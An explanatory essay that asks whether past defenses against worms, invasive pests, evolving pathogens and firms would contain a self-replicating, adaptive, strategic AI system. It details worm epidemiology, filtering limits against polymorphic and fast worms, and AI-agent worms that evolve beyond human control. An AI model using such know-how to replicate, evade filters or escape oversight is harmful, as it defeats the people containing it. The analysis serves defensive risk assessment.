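# Whether defenses that worked against worms, pests, pathogens and firms would contain a system combining their properties

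## What is being asked, and what counts as containment?

Containment means keeping a population from growing or from leaving a bounded area. It does not require removing every member. People have practiced it, with mixed results, on targets that have little else in common. Administrators use patching and filtering to slow computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Governments quarantine, trap and poison invasive species, plants and animals that establish themselves outside their native range and do harm there. Doctors treat fast-evolving pathogens with several drugs at once. States use regulation and antitrust law to restrain firms, which pursue profits and plan around rules.

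Worms, pests, pathogens and firms each had some troublesome properties and lacked others. A combined system would be a single adversary that replicates, adapts and acts strategically. This prospect is now concrete enough to test. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a worm run by AI agents (AI models that have tools and a goal and choose their own steps) spread through an isolated network of dissimilar machines. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that a warning about AI evolving outside human control overstated how close the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that nobody should wait for certainty when the possible losses include the collapse of society. Whoever is right, defenders would start with the defenses they already have, so it matters how far the record of those defenses applies to a combined system.

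The hopeful argument is that if one defense stopped something with one property, and another stopped something with a second property, the two defenses together should stop something with both.

Reasoning of this form is often sound, but it holds only if neither property helps a system get past the defense against the other. A raincoat and a sweater together keep out cold rain because cold does not help water through the coat. An umbrella keeps off rain on a still day, and its owner can easily stand up in a dry wind, but in a storm the wind turns the umbrella inside out. Separate successes cannot establish that the condition holds, because everything that defense A stopped had property 1 but lacked property 2, and may have been stopped partly because of that lack.

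William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890), which The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes at length, contrasts iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card laid over its poles, but Romeo will climb over a wall built between him and Juliet. The card holds the filings back because they cannot go around it, so no number of trials with filings would show how well a card works against something that can.

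### The properties

Self-replication means making working copies of oneself that can make further copies. A sourdough starter does this, because a spoonful in fresh flour becomes a second starter, and a spoonful of that becomes a third. A page in a photocopier does not, because the copy cannot copy anything. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, distinguishes replication, which is copying the information a new self requires, from reproduction, which is making the new self. In software the two are close but still distinct, because a program copied to a disk where nothing runs it has replicated without reproducing. The copies must also keep their structure from one generation to the next, as the definition of a replicator in *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* requires, but selection can act on them only if they vary a little. A blind replicator, such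 as a virus or a classic worm, copies itself without modeling its opponent or planning.

Adaptation is change that improves survival or spread under pressure. It can happen by selection. If someone mows a lawn every week for years, the plants that flower below the blade take it over, although no single plant has changed how it grows. Adaptation can also happen by learning, as when a squirrel gets into a new bird feeder after a dozen falls.

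Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they adapt, in a tower that Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures, on the bottom floor, adapt only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error within a lifetime. Popperian creatures can test an option internally and discard it before acting, which is roughly what planning is. Gregorian creatures, above them, use social tools, especially language. For a defender, the floors differ in what a failed attempt looks like. A Darwinian failure is a dead organism, while a Skinnerian failure is a visible attempt from which the attacker may learn which defense stopped it. A Popperian failure may leave no trace, because it happened inside the attacker.

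Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model the difference mathematically. They consider a population whose environment suddenly changes. A share q₀ of its members already behaves in a way that suits the new environment, and the rest behave in the old way. Under selection alone, no lineage changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the well-suited members outbreed the others. When q₀ is small, the expected time for this grows like log(1/q₀)/Δ, where Δ is the well-suited members' advantage in log growth per generation. If Δ is 0.2, an advantage of roughly 22 percent, a defender who cuts q₀ from one in a thousand to one in a million delays the expected adaptation by about 35 generations. Cutting q₀ to zero prevents adaptation entirely, because there are no well-suited members to select.

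In the model, removing every resistant member is a complete defense against selection alone, but at most a delay if members also learn and pass on what they learn to their descendants. If each generation closes a fifth of the gap between its behavior and the best behavior, only about a tenth of the gap remains after ten generations, even if no member behaved well at the start. Members that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one adapt faster still. The model favors the defender by leaving out mutation, which could supply the missing trait, but favors the attacker by assuming that learning always improves behavior. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary expects that AI capable of evolving could inherit acquired traits, as the learners in the model do, and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations.

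Goal-directedness separates Romeo from the filings, because he keeps the same end while varying the means. A commuter who takes the bus when the train isn't running does the same. Stepney's definition of agency also requires the agent to set its goals autonomously, and she reports a proposal to treat agency as a spectrum, based on how much low-level control it takes to get a system to do something.

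Acting strategically means choosing actions toward a goal in light of what an opponent is likely to do. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and speed up after it are acting strategically, and the camera records only their slower speeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveler who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff from which rocks crush one traveler in ten, and one has cobras that bite one in five. Anyone can rank the bridges after watching them for a while, because the rocks and cobras do not respond to the traveler's choice. If an armed pursuer waits on the far bank, she will expect him at the safe bridge, so he should avoid it, but she can work that out too, and so on without end. Game theory does find a best course for both of them, though it is no longer a simple ranking. A defense's success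 rate against blind replicators is like the frequency of rockfalls, and it may not hold against an opponent who has studied the defense.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers and regulators check AI systems for such properties one at a time: whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether they vary, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether the system can reach browsers, cloud accounts or other parts of the outside world. Together, the answers bear on what they consider the central safety question, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their list omits strategy, but they add that deception matters more once deceptive variants can persist and recombine.

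### What it means to say that a defense worked

Plant-health officials have had to agree on terms because trade depends on them. The IPPC Secretariat's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5 (Glossary of Phytosanitary Terms)* (2024), which annotates the official vocabulary of the International Plant Protection Convention, defines containment as the use of measures in and around an infested area to prevent a pest from spreading. Eradication uses measures to eliminate the pest from an area, while suppression uses them within an infested area to reduce the population. In practice, suppression takes continued effort to hold a pest at a tolerable level. "Control" covers all three, so a pest reported as "under control" may have been contained, eradicated or only suppressed.

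Medicine defines these terms differently. *Towards the endgame and beyond* reserves "eradication" for a permanent worldwide reduction to zero, with no further risk of reintroduction, and uses "elimination" for zero cases in one region. The plant-health sense of "eradication" is more convenient for comparisons because it covers removing rats from an island, or a worm from a company's network, while both persist elsewhere.

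By the medical standard, success is very rare. Smallpox is the only human disease that any program has eradicated, according to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, and campaigns against malaria, hookworm and yellow fever failed. For invasive species, *Genetic Biocontrol for Invasive Species* notes that eradication is often impractical once a species has established itself, and that most control efforts aim only to keep the harm to an acceptable level. Funders have often ended eradication programs when catches fell, and people then counted the programs as failures. But *Evaluating the "recovery level" of endangered species without prior information* found that at some sites where the invader survived, native species had recovered to the numbers their habitat could support. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental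 Wins* therefore asks managers to state beforehand which native species to protect, how many invaders to tolerate, for how long and at what annual cost.

Deterrence acts on the target's decisions rather than on numbers or boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Hobbes, who wanted a government to punish promise-breakers so severely that they would be worse off than if they had kept their promises. An army that shoots deserters relies on the same calculation. Deterrence needs a target that can foresee the penalty and has something to lose, so nobody can deter a virus. Success also looks different from the other cases, because a firm that obeys the law keeps trading and may grow, and no regulator considers its survival a defeat.

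In the hopeful argument, "it worked" may mean that a worm stopped spreading, a pest became tolerable, an infection cleared in one patient, or a firm judged a violation too expensive. None of these outcomes is eradication, and some might be worth less against a combined system. Suppression leaves survivors, which do little harm if they merely persist but could do a good deal if they learn from what happened to the others. A threat to shut down one copy may deter little if a thousand others would go on pursuing the same goal.

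### The reproduction number

Whether a population of self-copying things grows or shrinks depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed. If each copy makes two and then disappears, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If R is 0.5, a population of 1,000 falls to about one in the same number of generations. If R is 1, the population stays the same size on average.

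A defender can push R below 1 without blocking every copy. R₀ is the value of R in a population where everyone is susceptible. If a measure protects a proportion p of that population, *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the effective R as R₀(1 − p). Protecting 60 percent of machines would therefore stop a worm with an R₀ of 2, by bringing R down to 0.8, but not one with an R₀ of 4, because R would still be 1.6. The worm also dies out faster the further R falls below 1. At an R of 0.75, 1,000 copies take about 24 generations to fall to one, more than twice as long as at 0.5, and an adaptive adversary could use the extra time to change.

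R can change with circumstances, even for ordinary diseases. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) explains that R₀ depends on behavior and surroundings as well as biology, that researchers rarely measure it directly, and that estimates vary with the model used. A combined system might be able to change R through its own actions. In the simplest epidemic models, summarized in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, R₀ equals β/γ, the rate of transmission divided by the rate of recovery. For software, removal takes the place of recovery. A variant that gets into twice as many machines in the same time doubles β, and so doubles R. A copy that hides well enough to last twice as long halves γ, which also doubles R without raising the rate of transmission. Either change would raise an R of 0.5 to 1, and both together would raise it to 2.

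R has no obvious meaning for a firm that makes no copies of itself, so it can measure only part of what the four defenses achieved. The table lists the property each defense addresses and the one its target mostly lacked. Some targets had the missing property to some degree, since rats grow wary of traps and invasive species evolve.

| Defense | Target | Property it addresses | Property the target lacked |
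|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and filtering | Computer worms | Self-replication | Adaptation: a classic worm could not devise a new way in |
| Quarantine, trapping and removal | Invasive species | Self-replication, with self-sustaining spread | Strategy: the species does not plan around the campaign against it |
| Drug combinations | Pathogens | Adaptation by selection | Planning: a pathogen cannot prepare for a drug it has not met |
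| Regulation and antitrust | Firms | Goal-directedness and strategy | Self-replication: a firm cannot cheaply make working copies of itself |

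## How have computer worms and invasive species been contained?

To contain blind replicators, which include classic worms and most invasive species, a defender only has to reduce R, the average number of new copies each one produces, below 1 and keep it there.

For a worm that picks its targets at random, the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose each infected machine sends r probes a second, and each probe goes to one of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the internet's older numbering system. If N of those addresses belong to vulnerable machines, and an infected machine keeps probing for T seconds before someone cuts it off, then early in an outbreak

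R = r × (N / 4.3 billion) × T

Patching reduces N by correcting the program flaw that lets the worm in, so a patched machine can receive the worm without becoming infected. Quarantine reduces contact between machines: administrators can disconnect infected machines, which shortens T, or filter traffic between networks so that fewer probes arrive.

*Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It treats patching as immunity and network isolation as quarantine, and sets R below 1 as a response team's working target. It also notes that machines differ widely in how many others they can reach. A server that checks everyone's passwords or distributes software to a whole company acts as a super-spreader, so protecting it lowers R far more than protecting a laptop does.

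R is hard to measure during an outbreak, partly because an infected machine may not be attacking others at the time. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, studied 15 recordings of the WannaCry worm attacking machines in a virtual network. Infected machines paused for long and irregular periods between attacks, and a model with a dormant state fitted the recordings better than the standard epidemic models. In that model, a dormant machine always resumes attacking eventually, so without intervention, the pauses affect when it infects others but not how many. A defender who counts only the machines currently attacking will therefore underestimate how many are infected.

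### Three outbreaks

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that had been public for a month before the worm spread widely. A security company described the flaw on June 18, 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on July 12 and did little damage, because every copy generated its random targets from the same starting number, so all the copies attacked the same machines in the same order. A version without that mistake began to spread on July 19.

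In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the Code Red worm by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, which receive little legitimate traffic. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The spread stopped at midnight with little help from defenders, because the worm's author had programmed it to infect machines only until the 19th of each month and then flood the White House website with traffic.

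That left administrators twelve days to prepare for the next round, which the press widely predicted. Every day the researchers tested 10,000 machines drawn at random from those infected in July, and they found that the number with the patch grew by only about 1.5 percent a day. On August 1 the worm started again and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. Patching probably made the second outbreak smaller, but it was still enormous, and the patched share climbed from 32 to 64 percent only after it began.

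The formula explains why patching a third of the machines helped so little. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. Left alone for ten hours, it would infect 30 others at the early rate. Patching a third of the machines brings that down to 20, and getting below 1 by patching alone would take a patched share of about 97 percent. (The real worm grew more slowly than these round numbers imply, doubling about every 37 minutes, but not slowly enough to change the conclusion.)

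Nobody was likely to reach 97 percent. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home, which suggests office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. By mid-August owners had patched 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain but only 13 percent in China.

The Slammer worm spread too quickly in January 2003 for a patching campaign to contain it. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that had been discovered six months earlier and already had a patch. CAIDA (2003), a research group that monitors internet traffic, reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

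Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for a response. A machine infected with Slammer could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, which early in the outbreak meant about 4,000 a second on average. At that rate, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives one new victim per infected machine about every 14 seconds. To keep R below 1, defenders would have had to find and disconnect each infected machine faster than that.

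Filtering was too slow to contain Slammer, although the worm was simple to block. It was easy to recognize, and it traveled through a port (a numbered channel for a particular kind of traffic) that little else used, so blocking the port did almost no harm to legitimate traffic. Many sites were filtering within an hour, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. The filters only relieved the congestion, which had already led to canceled flights and put cash machines out of service. *Inside the Slammer Worm* notes that if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, administrators might never have found many of the infected machines.

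WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, began spreading on the morning of May 12, 2017. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while The Herald reported more than 300,000 in 150. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and health officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 canceled appointments.

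A patch was available this time too, and the health service's technical body had sent urgent alerts about it in March and April. Every infected health organization was running a version of Windows that was either unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support, and most of the infected devices ran a supported version that hadn't been patched. Properly managed firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a network, would have protected even the unpatched devices. The technical body had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and passed none of them, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

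Each copy of the WannaCry worm began by trying to contact a particular web address, and quit if it got a response. On the evening of the first day of the outbreak, a security researcher made the address respond. This worked on copies all over the world because they all ran the same check, but it would not have worked on a version without the check.

Patching and filtering did not end the first wave of Code Red, Slammer or WannaCry. Code Red and WannaCry stopped because of instructions in their own code, and Slammer ran out of machines to infect. Patching did protect the machines that had it and shrink the second round of Code Red, but that does not show that defenders know how to contain worms.

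### How fast and how widely filtering must act

A quarantine prepared in advance might have done better. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues tested what one would require by simulating a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each infected machine. They called a defense completely effective if no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. A worm that happens to find victims early spreads much faster than average, so they ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged the defense by the infection level that 95 percent of runs did not exceed.

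One simulation study compared two methods of blocking worms. Address blacklisting circulates a list of infected machines, and every recipient of the list discards whatever those machines send. Content filtering discards any traffic that contains the worm's signature, a stretch of data that appears in every copy. In the first set of simulations, every machine on the internet took part in the blocking and received warnings at the same moment.

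Under those ideal conditions, blacklisting contained the worm if the system reacted within 20 minutes, and content filtering did so if it reacted within two hours. The 20-minute limit follows from the formula, since an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. Blacklisting each machine sooner than that keeps R below 1, but if it takes longer the worm keeps growing, because each new infection has to be listed separately and the list always lags behind. Content filtering needs only one captured copy to get a signature that matches all the others, so the worm spreads freely until the filters come on and then stops.

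*Internet Quarantine* states that content filtering's advantage over blacklisting depends on the worm's copies being alike. A polymorphic worm regularly changes the form of its code, so no single signature fits every copy. In the extreme case, each infected machine would need its own signature, and content filtering would work no better than blacklisting. For a worm as fast as Code Red, this change alone would cut the time defenders have from two hours to 20 minutes.

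Faster worms also leave less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10 percent required blacklisting to start within 3 minutes or filtering to start within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes, which rules out any procedure that waits for a person to review the evidence. Slammer averaged four times that probe rate, although it had fewer machines to find.

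The results were worse when only some networks took part. The researchers took a 2001 map of the internet's connections, marked the machines that Code Red had infected, and gave the filters two hours to react. When three quarters of customer networks filtered the traffic crossing their borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by large internet service providers worked much better because most traffic passes through them. When the 40 largest took part, infections stayed below 5 percent.

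Even that arrangement failed against faster worms. The 100 largest providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between vulnerable networks. Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, they could not hold infections below 18 percent even if they reacted in less than a second, because the worm kept spreading along the remaining 0.3 percent of paths. Reacting faster cannot make up for a gap in coverage, because random probing finds the uncovered paths without any information about where they are.

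Another proposal was to slow worms down by limiting how often a computer could contact machines it had not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, a worm might spread ten times more slowly, but its growth would still be exponential.

Since 2003, home routers have come to shield most computers from random probes, and operating systems now install many patches automatically, so the specific thresholds are out of date. But to contain a worm, defenders still have to act before the typical infected machine finds its next victim, and on nearly every path it could use.

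### The race between patches and attacks

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Computer owners had 23 days to install the patch before Code Red's fast version appeared, about two months before WannaCry, and six months before Slammer. More recent figures suggest that defenders can no longer count on having time to install a patch before an attack.

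*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Patching has meanwhile slowed. Verizon's annual study of data breaches examined how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CyberScoop reported that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of listed flaws that organizations fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploiting flaws overtook stolen passwords in that period as the most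 common way into a network. It was the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen passwords had not ranked first.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, follows each vulnerable machine from the day its flaw was added to the government's list. After 28 days, 35 percent of cases were still open, up from 27 percent a year earlier. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of closing soon. Abbasi's explanation is that defenders are working harder but the number of flaws has grown faster.

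These figures do not show that worms now routinely arrive before patches. One is a mean and the other a median, they come from different data, and most of the attacks behind them were intrusions by people rather than outbreaks of self-copying code. Someone who knows of a secret flaw also has a reason to use it sparingly rather than in a worm, because wide use leads defenders to it. But patching cannot reduce N until a patch exists, so the first wave of a worm that used an unknown flaw would meet only filters, firewalls and the internal divisions of each network. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also cautions that the study's data predate the latest frontier AI models, so the trend may have changed since.

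### Removing animals from islands

Rats breed far more slowly than computer worms copy themselves, which gives people time to plan. But a seabird colony can't be made resistant to rats the way a computer can be patched against a worm, so most campaigns against established animals depend on removing them faster than they reproduce.

Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien list the conditions for eradicating a pest in *Eradication or Control for Vertebrate Pests?* (1995). People must remove animals faster than the population can replace them, at every density. No animals may arrive from outside, and every animal capable of breeding must be at risk from the traps, guns or poison. Managers should also be able to detect the animals when very few remain, the benefits should justify the cost, and the public should be willing to accept the campaign.

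The first condition, that removal must outpace population growth at every density, is equivalent to keeping R below 1. If a population would double in a year when left alone, hunters have to take more than half of it each year, and if it would triple, more than two thirds. This is hardest at low density, because each animal takes longer to find, while the survivors have more food and often breed faster. A campaign can therefore go well for years and then stall with a few percent of the population left. Small populations of some species shrink without further hunting because their members need one another to breed or feed (a strong Allee effect), but managers cannot assume this will happen with rats or goats.

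The last animals in an eradication can cost far more to remove, per animal, than the rest. *Bio-economics of large-scale eradication of feral goats from Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz et al., 2009) reports that hunters removed more than 79,000 goats from the island in under four and a half years, for about $6.1 million. The last thousand goats cost $2 million of that, or about $2,000 each, compared with roughly $50 each for the rest. To find them, the hunters released "Judas goats" fitted with radio collars. Because goats seek company, these led the hunters to the ones still in hiding.

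Even a low R cannot bring a population to zero if new animals keep arriving. With an R of 0.5 and ten arrivals in each generation, the population settles at about 20 while the campaign lasts and grows again if it ends. On islands, the sea limits immigration. On South Georgia, a large island in the far South Atlantic, glaciers also divided the rats into separate populations that could not mix. Teams could therefore clear one zone at a time between 2011 and 2015 without worrying that rats would return from the next. The organizers declared the island free of rodents in 2018.

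Helicopters drop poisoned bait in overlapping strips so that some falls within the range of every breeding rat. Coverage has to be almost perfect. In 2011, a campaign on Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, killed more than 99 percent of the island's tens of thousands of rats, but a few dozen survived and their descendants repopulated the island within a few years. The campaign failed to eradicate the rats, though it would have been a great, if brief, success if the goal had been suppression.

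When managers can meet the conditions for eradication, they usually succeed. Spatz and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, found that 88 percent of 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands over more than a century succeeded. The number of eradications each year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area treated each year has continued to rise as teams take on larger islands. These islands were chosen because eradication looked possible there, so the success rate would be a poor guide to the odds on an island picked at random, let alone on a continent.

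### Fire ants on the mainland

The American campaign against the red imported fire ant shows how badly eradication can go when the conditions do not hold. The ant, a South American species with a painful sting, reached the port of Mobile, Alabama, around the 1930s. In 1957 Congress funded a program to eradicate it from the South. Aircraft first spread the insecticides heptachlor and dieldrin, which killed birds, fish and livestock as well as ants. From the early 1960s they spread mirex instead, a slow-acting poison in bait that worker ants carried home and fed to their queens.

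Mirex bait often killed the great majority of fire ant colonies where it was applied. But a mature colony can send out hundreds or thousands of winged queens in a year, and a single mated queen can start a new colony on treated ground. Some queens fly for miles, and others travel in the soil around nursery plants, which the government tried to prevent by quarantining shipments from infested areas. The bait also killed native ants that would have competed with fire ants or eaten their young queens, so fire ants were often the first to return. By the time the Environmental Protection Agency ended the use of mirex in the late 1970s, fire ants occupied several times as much land as when the program began.

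New Zealand did eradicate the ant after a nest turned up at Auckland airport in 2001. Officials destroyed the nest and searched the surrounding area for others. The ants still occupied a small, known area, and the sea kept more from arriving except as stowaways. In the American South, aircraft could clear a county, but queens flew in from the next one. Killing 90 percent of a population in one place, even repeatedly, does not eradicate it if more keep arriving from elsewhere.

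### What the defenses relied on

Defenses against computer worms relied on each worm having a fixed set of attack methods. Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry each spread through one or two known flaws, and their copies could not find others. One patch therefore protected a machine from every copy of a worm, and one signature could in principle identify every copy. A patch could also protect against later worms. Machines patched against Code Red were safe from CodeRedII, an unrelated program that appeared in August 2001 and used the same flaw.

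The protection was narrower against attacks that used more than one method. NotPetya, a destructive program that struck a month after WannaCry, entered companies through a tampered update to software they trusted. It then moved between machines partly by using stolen passwords and administrators' remote-work tools. As Flowerday and colleagues stress, the best defense depends on how the attack spreads. Patching works against a worm that exploits a flaw, but when an attack uses stolen credentials, defenders have to lock down accounts and privileges. They may also have to suspend software updates, which also deliver patches. NotPetya's creators had supplied its methods in advance, so defenders could list them after analyzing the program. That list would go out of date if people kept issuing new versions, as they did with Conficker in 2008 and 2009, or if a worm run by AI agents could find new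 methods for itself.

Island eradications relied on a boundary the animals could not cross and on the animals continuing to eat the bait. A rat that falls ill after eating a little fast-acting poison may survive and avoid that bait afterward, so campaigns use anticoagulants, which take several days to kill. A rat has usually eaten a fatal dose by the time it feels sick.

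## Why do drug combinations work against pathogens that evolve?

In the late 1950s, anticoagulant rat bait stopped working on some Scottish farms. A few rats had carried a mutation that let them survive it, and after years of poisoning, their descendants had replaced most of the others. Viruses, bacteria and parasites become resistant to drugs in the same way, but much faster, because they are far more numerous and many reproduce within hours or days. Doctors' best response has been to give several drugs at once.

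A drug can be defeated by a mutation it did not cause. Ribeiro and Bonhoeffer (2000), in *Production of resistant HIV mutants during antiretroviral therapy*, explain that resistant virus may already exist at a low level when treatment starts, or may arise later from virus that is still copying itself. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, conclude from several studies that the first is more likely, especially if the treatment is strong enough to suppress most copying. In that case, the drug removes the virus that was competing with the resistant mutants.

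HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, quickly evolved resistance to the first drugs used against it. The first of these, AZT, came into use in 1987, but according to *Running Loose or Getting Lost*, it didn't improve patients' long-term prospects when taken alone, because the virus became resistant. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly everyone who took the early HIV drugs had resistant virus within six months, and some had it within weeks. A single mutation was often enough to make the virus resistant.

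### The arithmetic

*HIV population dynamics in vivo* (1995) attributed HIV's rapid evolution to how often the virus copies itself within one person. An untreated patient produces about 10 billion new virions (free virus particles) a day, and HIV's copying machinery makes about 3 errors per 100,000 sites. If three drugs each fail against one particular mutation, and no mutation helps against more than one drug, a virion needs all three mutations to resist all three drugs. The chance that a new virion has a given mutation is 3 in 100,000. The chance that it has a given pair is the square of that, and the chance that it has all three is the cube. At 10 billion virions a day, this gives 300,000 with a given mutation each day, 9 with a given pair each day, and one with all three about every ten years.

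These familiar figures overstate the supply of mutants, because most virions never infect anything. Most errors occur when the virus copies its genes into the DNA of a newly infected cell, so the number of newly infected cells is a better guide to how many independent mutants arise. Perelson and Ribeiro estimate that about 100 million cells are newly infected each day, which lowers the estimate for every kind of mutant a hundredfold.

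| Mutations needed at once | Counting 10 billion virions a day | Counting 100 million newly infected cells a day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300,000 a day | 3,000 a day |
| Two | 9 a day | One every 11 days |
| Three | One every 10 years | One every 1,000 years |

The error rate is also a little high, because only about two thirds of the errors substitute one genetic letter for another, which is the usual kind of resistance mutation. Counting only those errors gives a rate of 2 in 100,000, which matches the cell-culture measurements cited in *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* (Zanini, Puller and colleagues, 2017). At that rate, the wait for a triple mutant would lengthen to more than 3,000 years.

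But the calculation also ignores that a virus with one mutation can survive for a while and mutate again, which helps the virus. It counts only mutants that acquire all their mutations in one round of copying. For viruses with one mutation, Zanini and colleagues use the standard result that if a mutation arises at rate μ and slows the virus's growth by a proportion s, its frequency settles at about μ/s. They sequenced virus from untreated patients over several years and estimated μ at 1.2 in 100,000 per site per day.

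If each resistance mutation reduces the virus's growth by 10 percent, about one infected cell in 8,000 carries any given mutation. Among 100 million infected cells, there would be about 12,000 single mutants and one or two double mutants at any time, but only about one patient in 6,000 would have a triple mutant. If each mutation reduces growth by just 1 percent, about one patient in six would have a triple mutant. *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* used similarly cautious assumptions in a model of treatment and found that viruses with three resistance mutations would generally exist before treatment, but viruses with four would not. With less cautious assumptions, triple mutants were generally absent too.

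So the odds against the virus depend heavily on how much resistance reduces its fitness when no drug is present, which the simple multiplication ignores. Even on the pessimistic assumption, a patient taking one drug has more than 100,000 cells infected with resistant virus on the first day, compared with one or none for a patient taking three.

### All at once or one after another

Three drugs give this protection only if the patient takes them together. Thousands of infected cells already contain virus that can resist the first drug, so if a doctor prescribes it alone, the descendants of that virus take over. When the doctor adds the second drug, nearly all the virus is resistant to the first, so one more mutation is enough to resist both. The third drug fails the same way. The virus ends up with the same three mutations it would have needed to resist the combination, but it acquires them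 one at a time.

Perelson and Ribeiro's best estimate of HIV's reproduction number (R), the average number of cells each infected cell goes on to infect, is about 8 early in an infection. A drug that blocks 95 percent of new cell infections lowers R to 0.4, but a mutant that fully resists the drug has an R of nearly 8 and spreads. If the patient is also taking two other drugs of the same strength and their effects multiply, the mutant's R is only 0.02, so it dies out before it can give rise to a mutant that resists two drugs.

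Tuberculosis provided the first clinical evidence. In a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948, 55 patients received the new antibiotic streptomycin with bed rest and 52 received bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the streptomycin patients and 14 of the others had died. But the researchers found resistant bacteria in 35 of the 41 streptomycin patients they tested, and after five years the gap had narrowed to 32 deaths with streptomycin and 35 without. A diseased lung can hold hundreds of millions of the bacteria, and roughly one in a million resists streptomycin before treatment begins.

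In its next trial, the Council randomly assigned more than 150 patients to streptomycin, to a weaker drug called PAS, or to both. Streptomycin-resistant bacteria appeared in about two thirds of patients who took streptomycin alone, but in only about a tenth of those who took both drugs. PAS helped mainly by killing bacteria that streptomycin could not.

HIV researchers learned the same lesson in the mid-1990s, when protease inhibitors, drugs that stop new virus particles from maturing, made three-drug treatment possible. The drug company Merck ran a trial with 97 people who had already taken AZT. They received the protease inhibitor indinavir, AZT with a related drug called lamivudine, or all three. After 24 weeks, the virus had fallen below the detection limit in 28 of the 31 people tested on all three drugs, 12 of the 28 on indinavir alone, and none of the 30 on AZT and lamivudine. In a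 larger American trial with 1,156 patients, about 6 percent of those on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those on AZT and lamivudine.

Merck's trial became a test of timing when the researchers moved everyone to all three drugs. After 100 weeks, the virus was still undetectable in nearly four fifths of the people who had started the three together, compared with 30 to 45 percent of those who had started with one or two and added the rest later. The groups were small, but the difference is about what one would expect from the arithmetic.

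The treatment did not rid any of these patients of HIV. The virus inserts its genes into long-lived immune cells, where it can lie dormant for decades, so the drugs only suppress it and have to be taken for life.

### When one mutation is enough after all

Resistance to three-drug HIV treatment was much rarer than resistance to one drug, but still far too common for multiplying the odds of resistance to each drug to be the whole explanation. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* points out that treatment often fails in patients whose virus has only one resistance mutation, although the other two drugs should still work against it. The paper suggests that combinations may work mainly by shrinking the virus population, which leaves fewer viruses to mutate.

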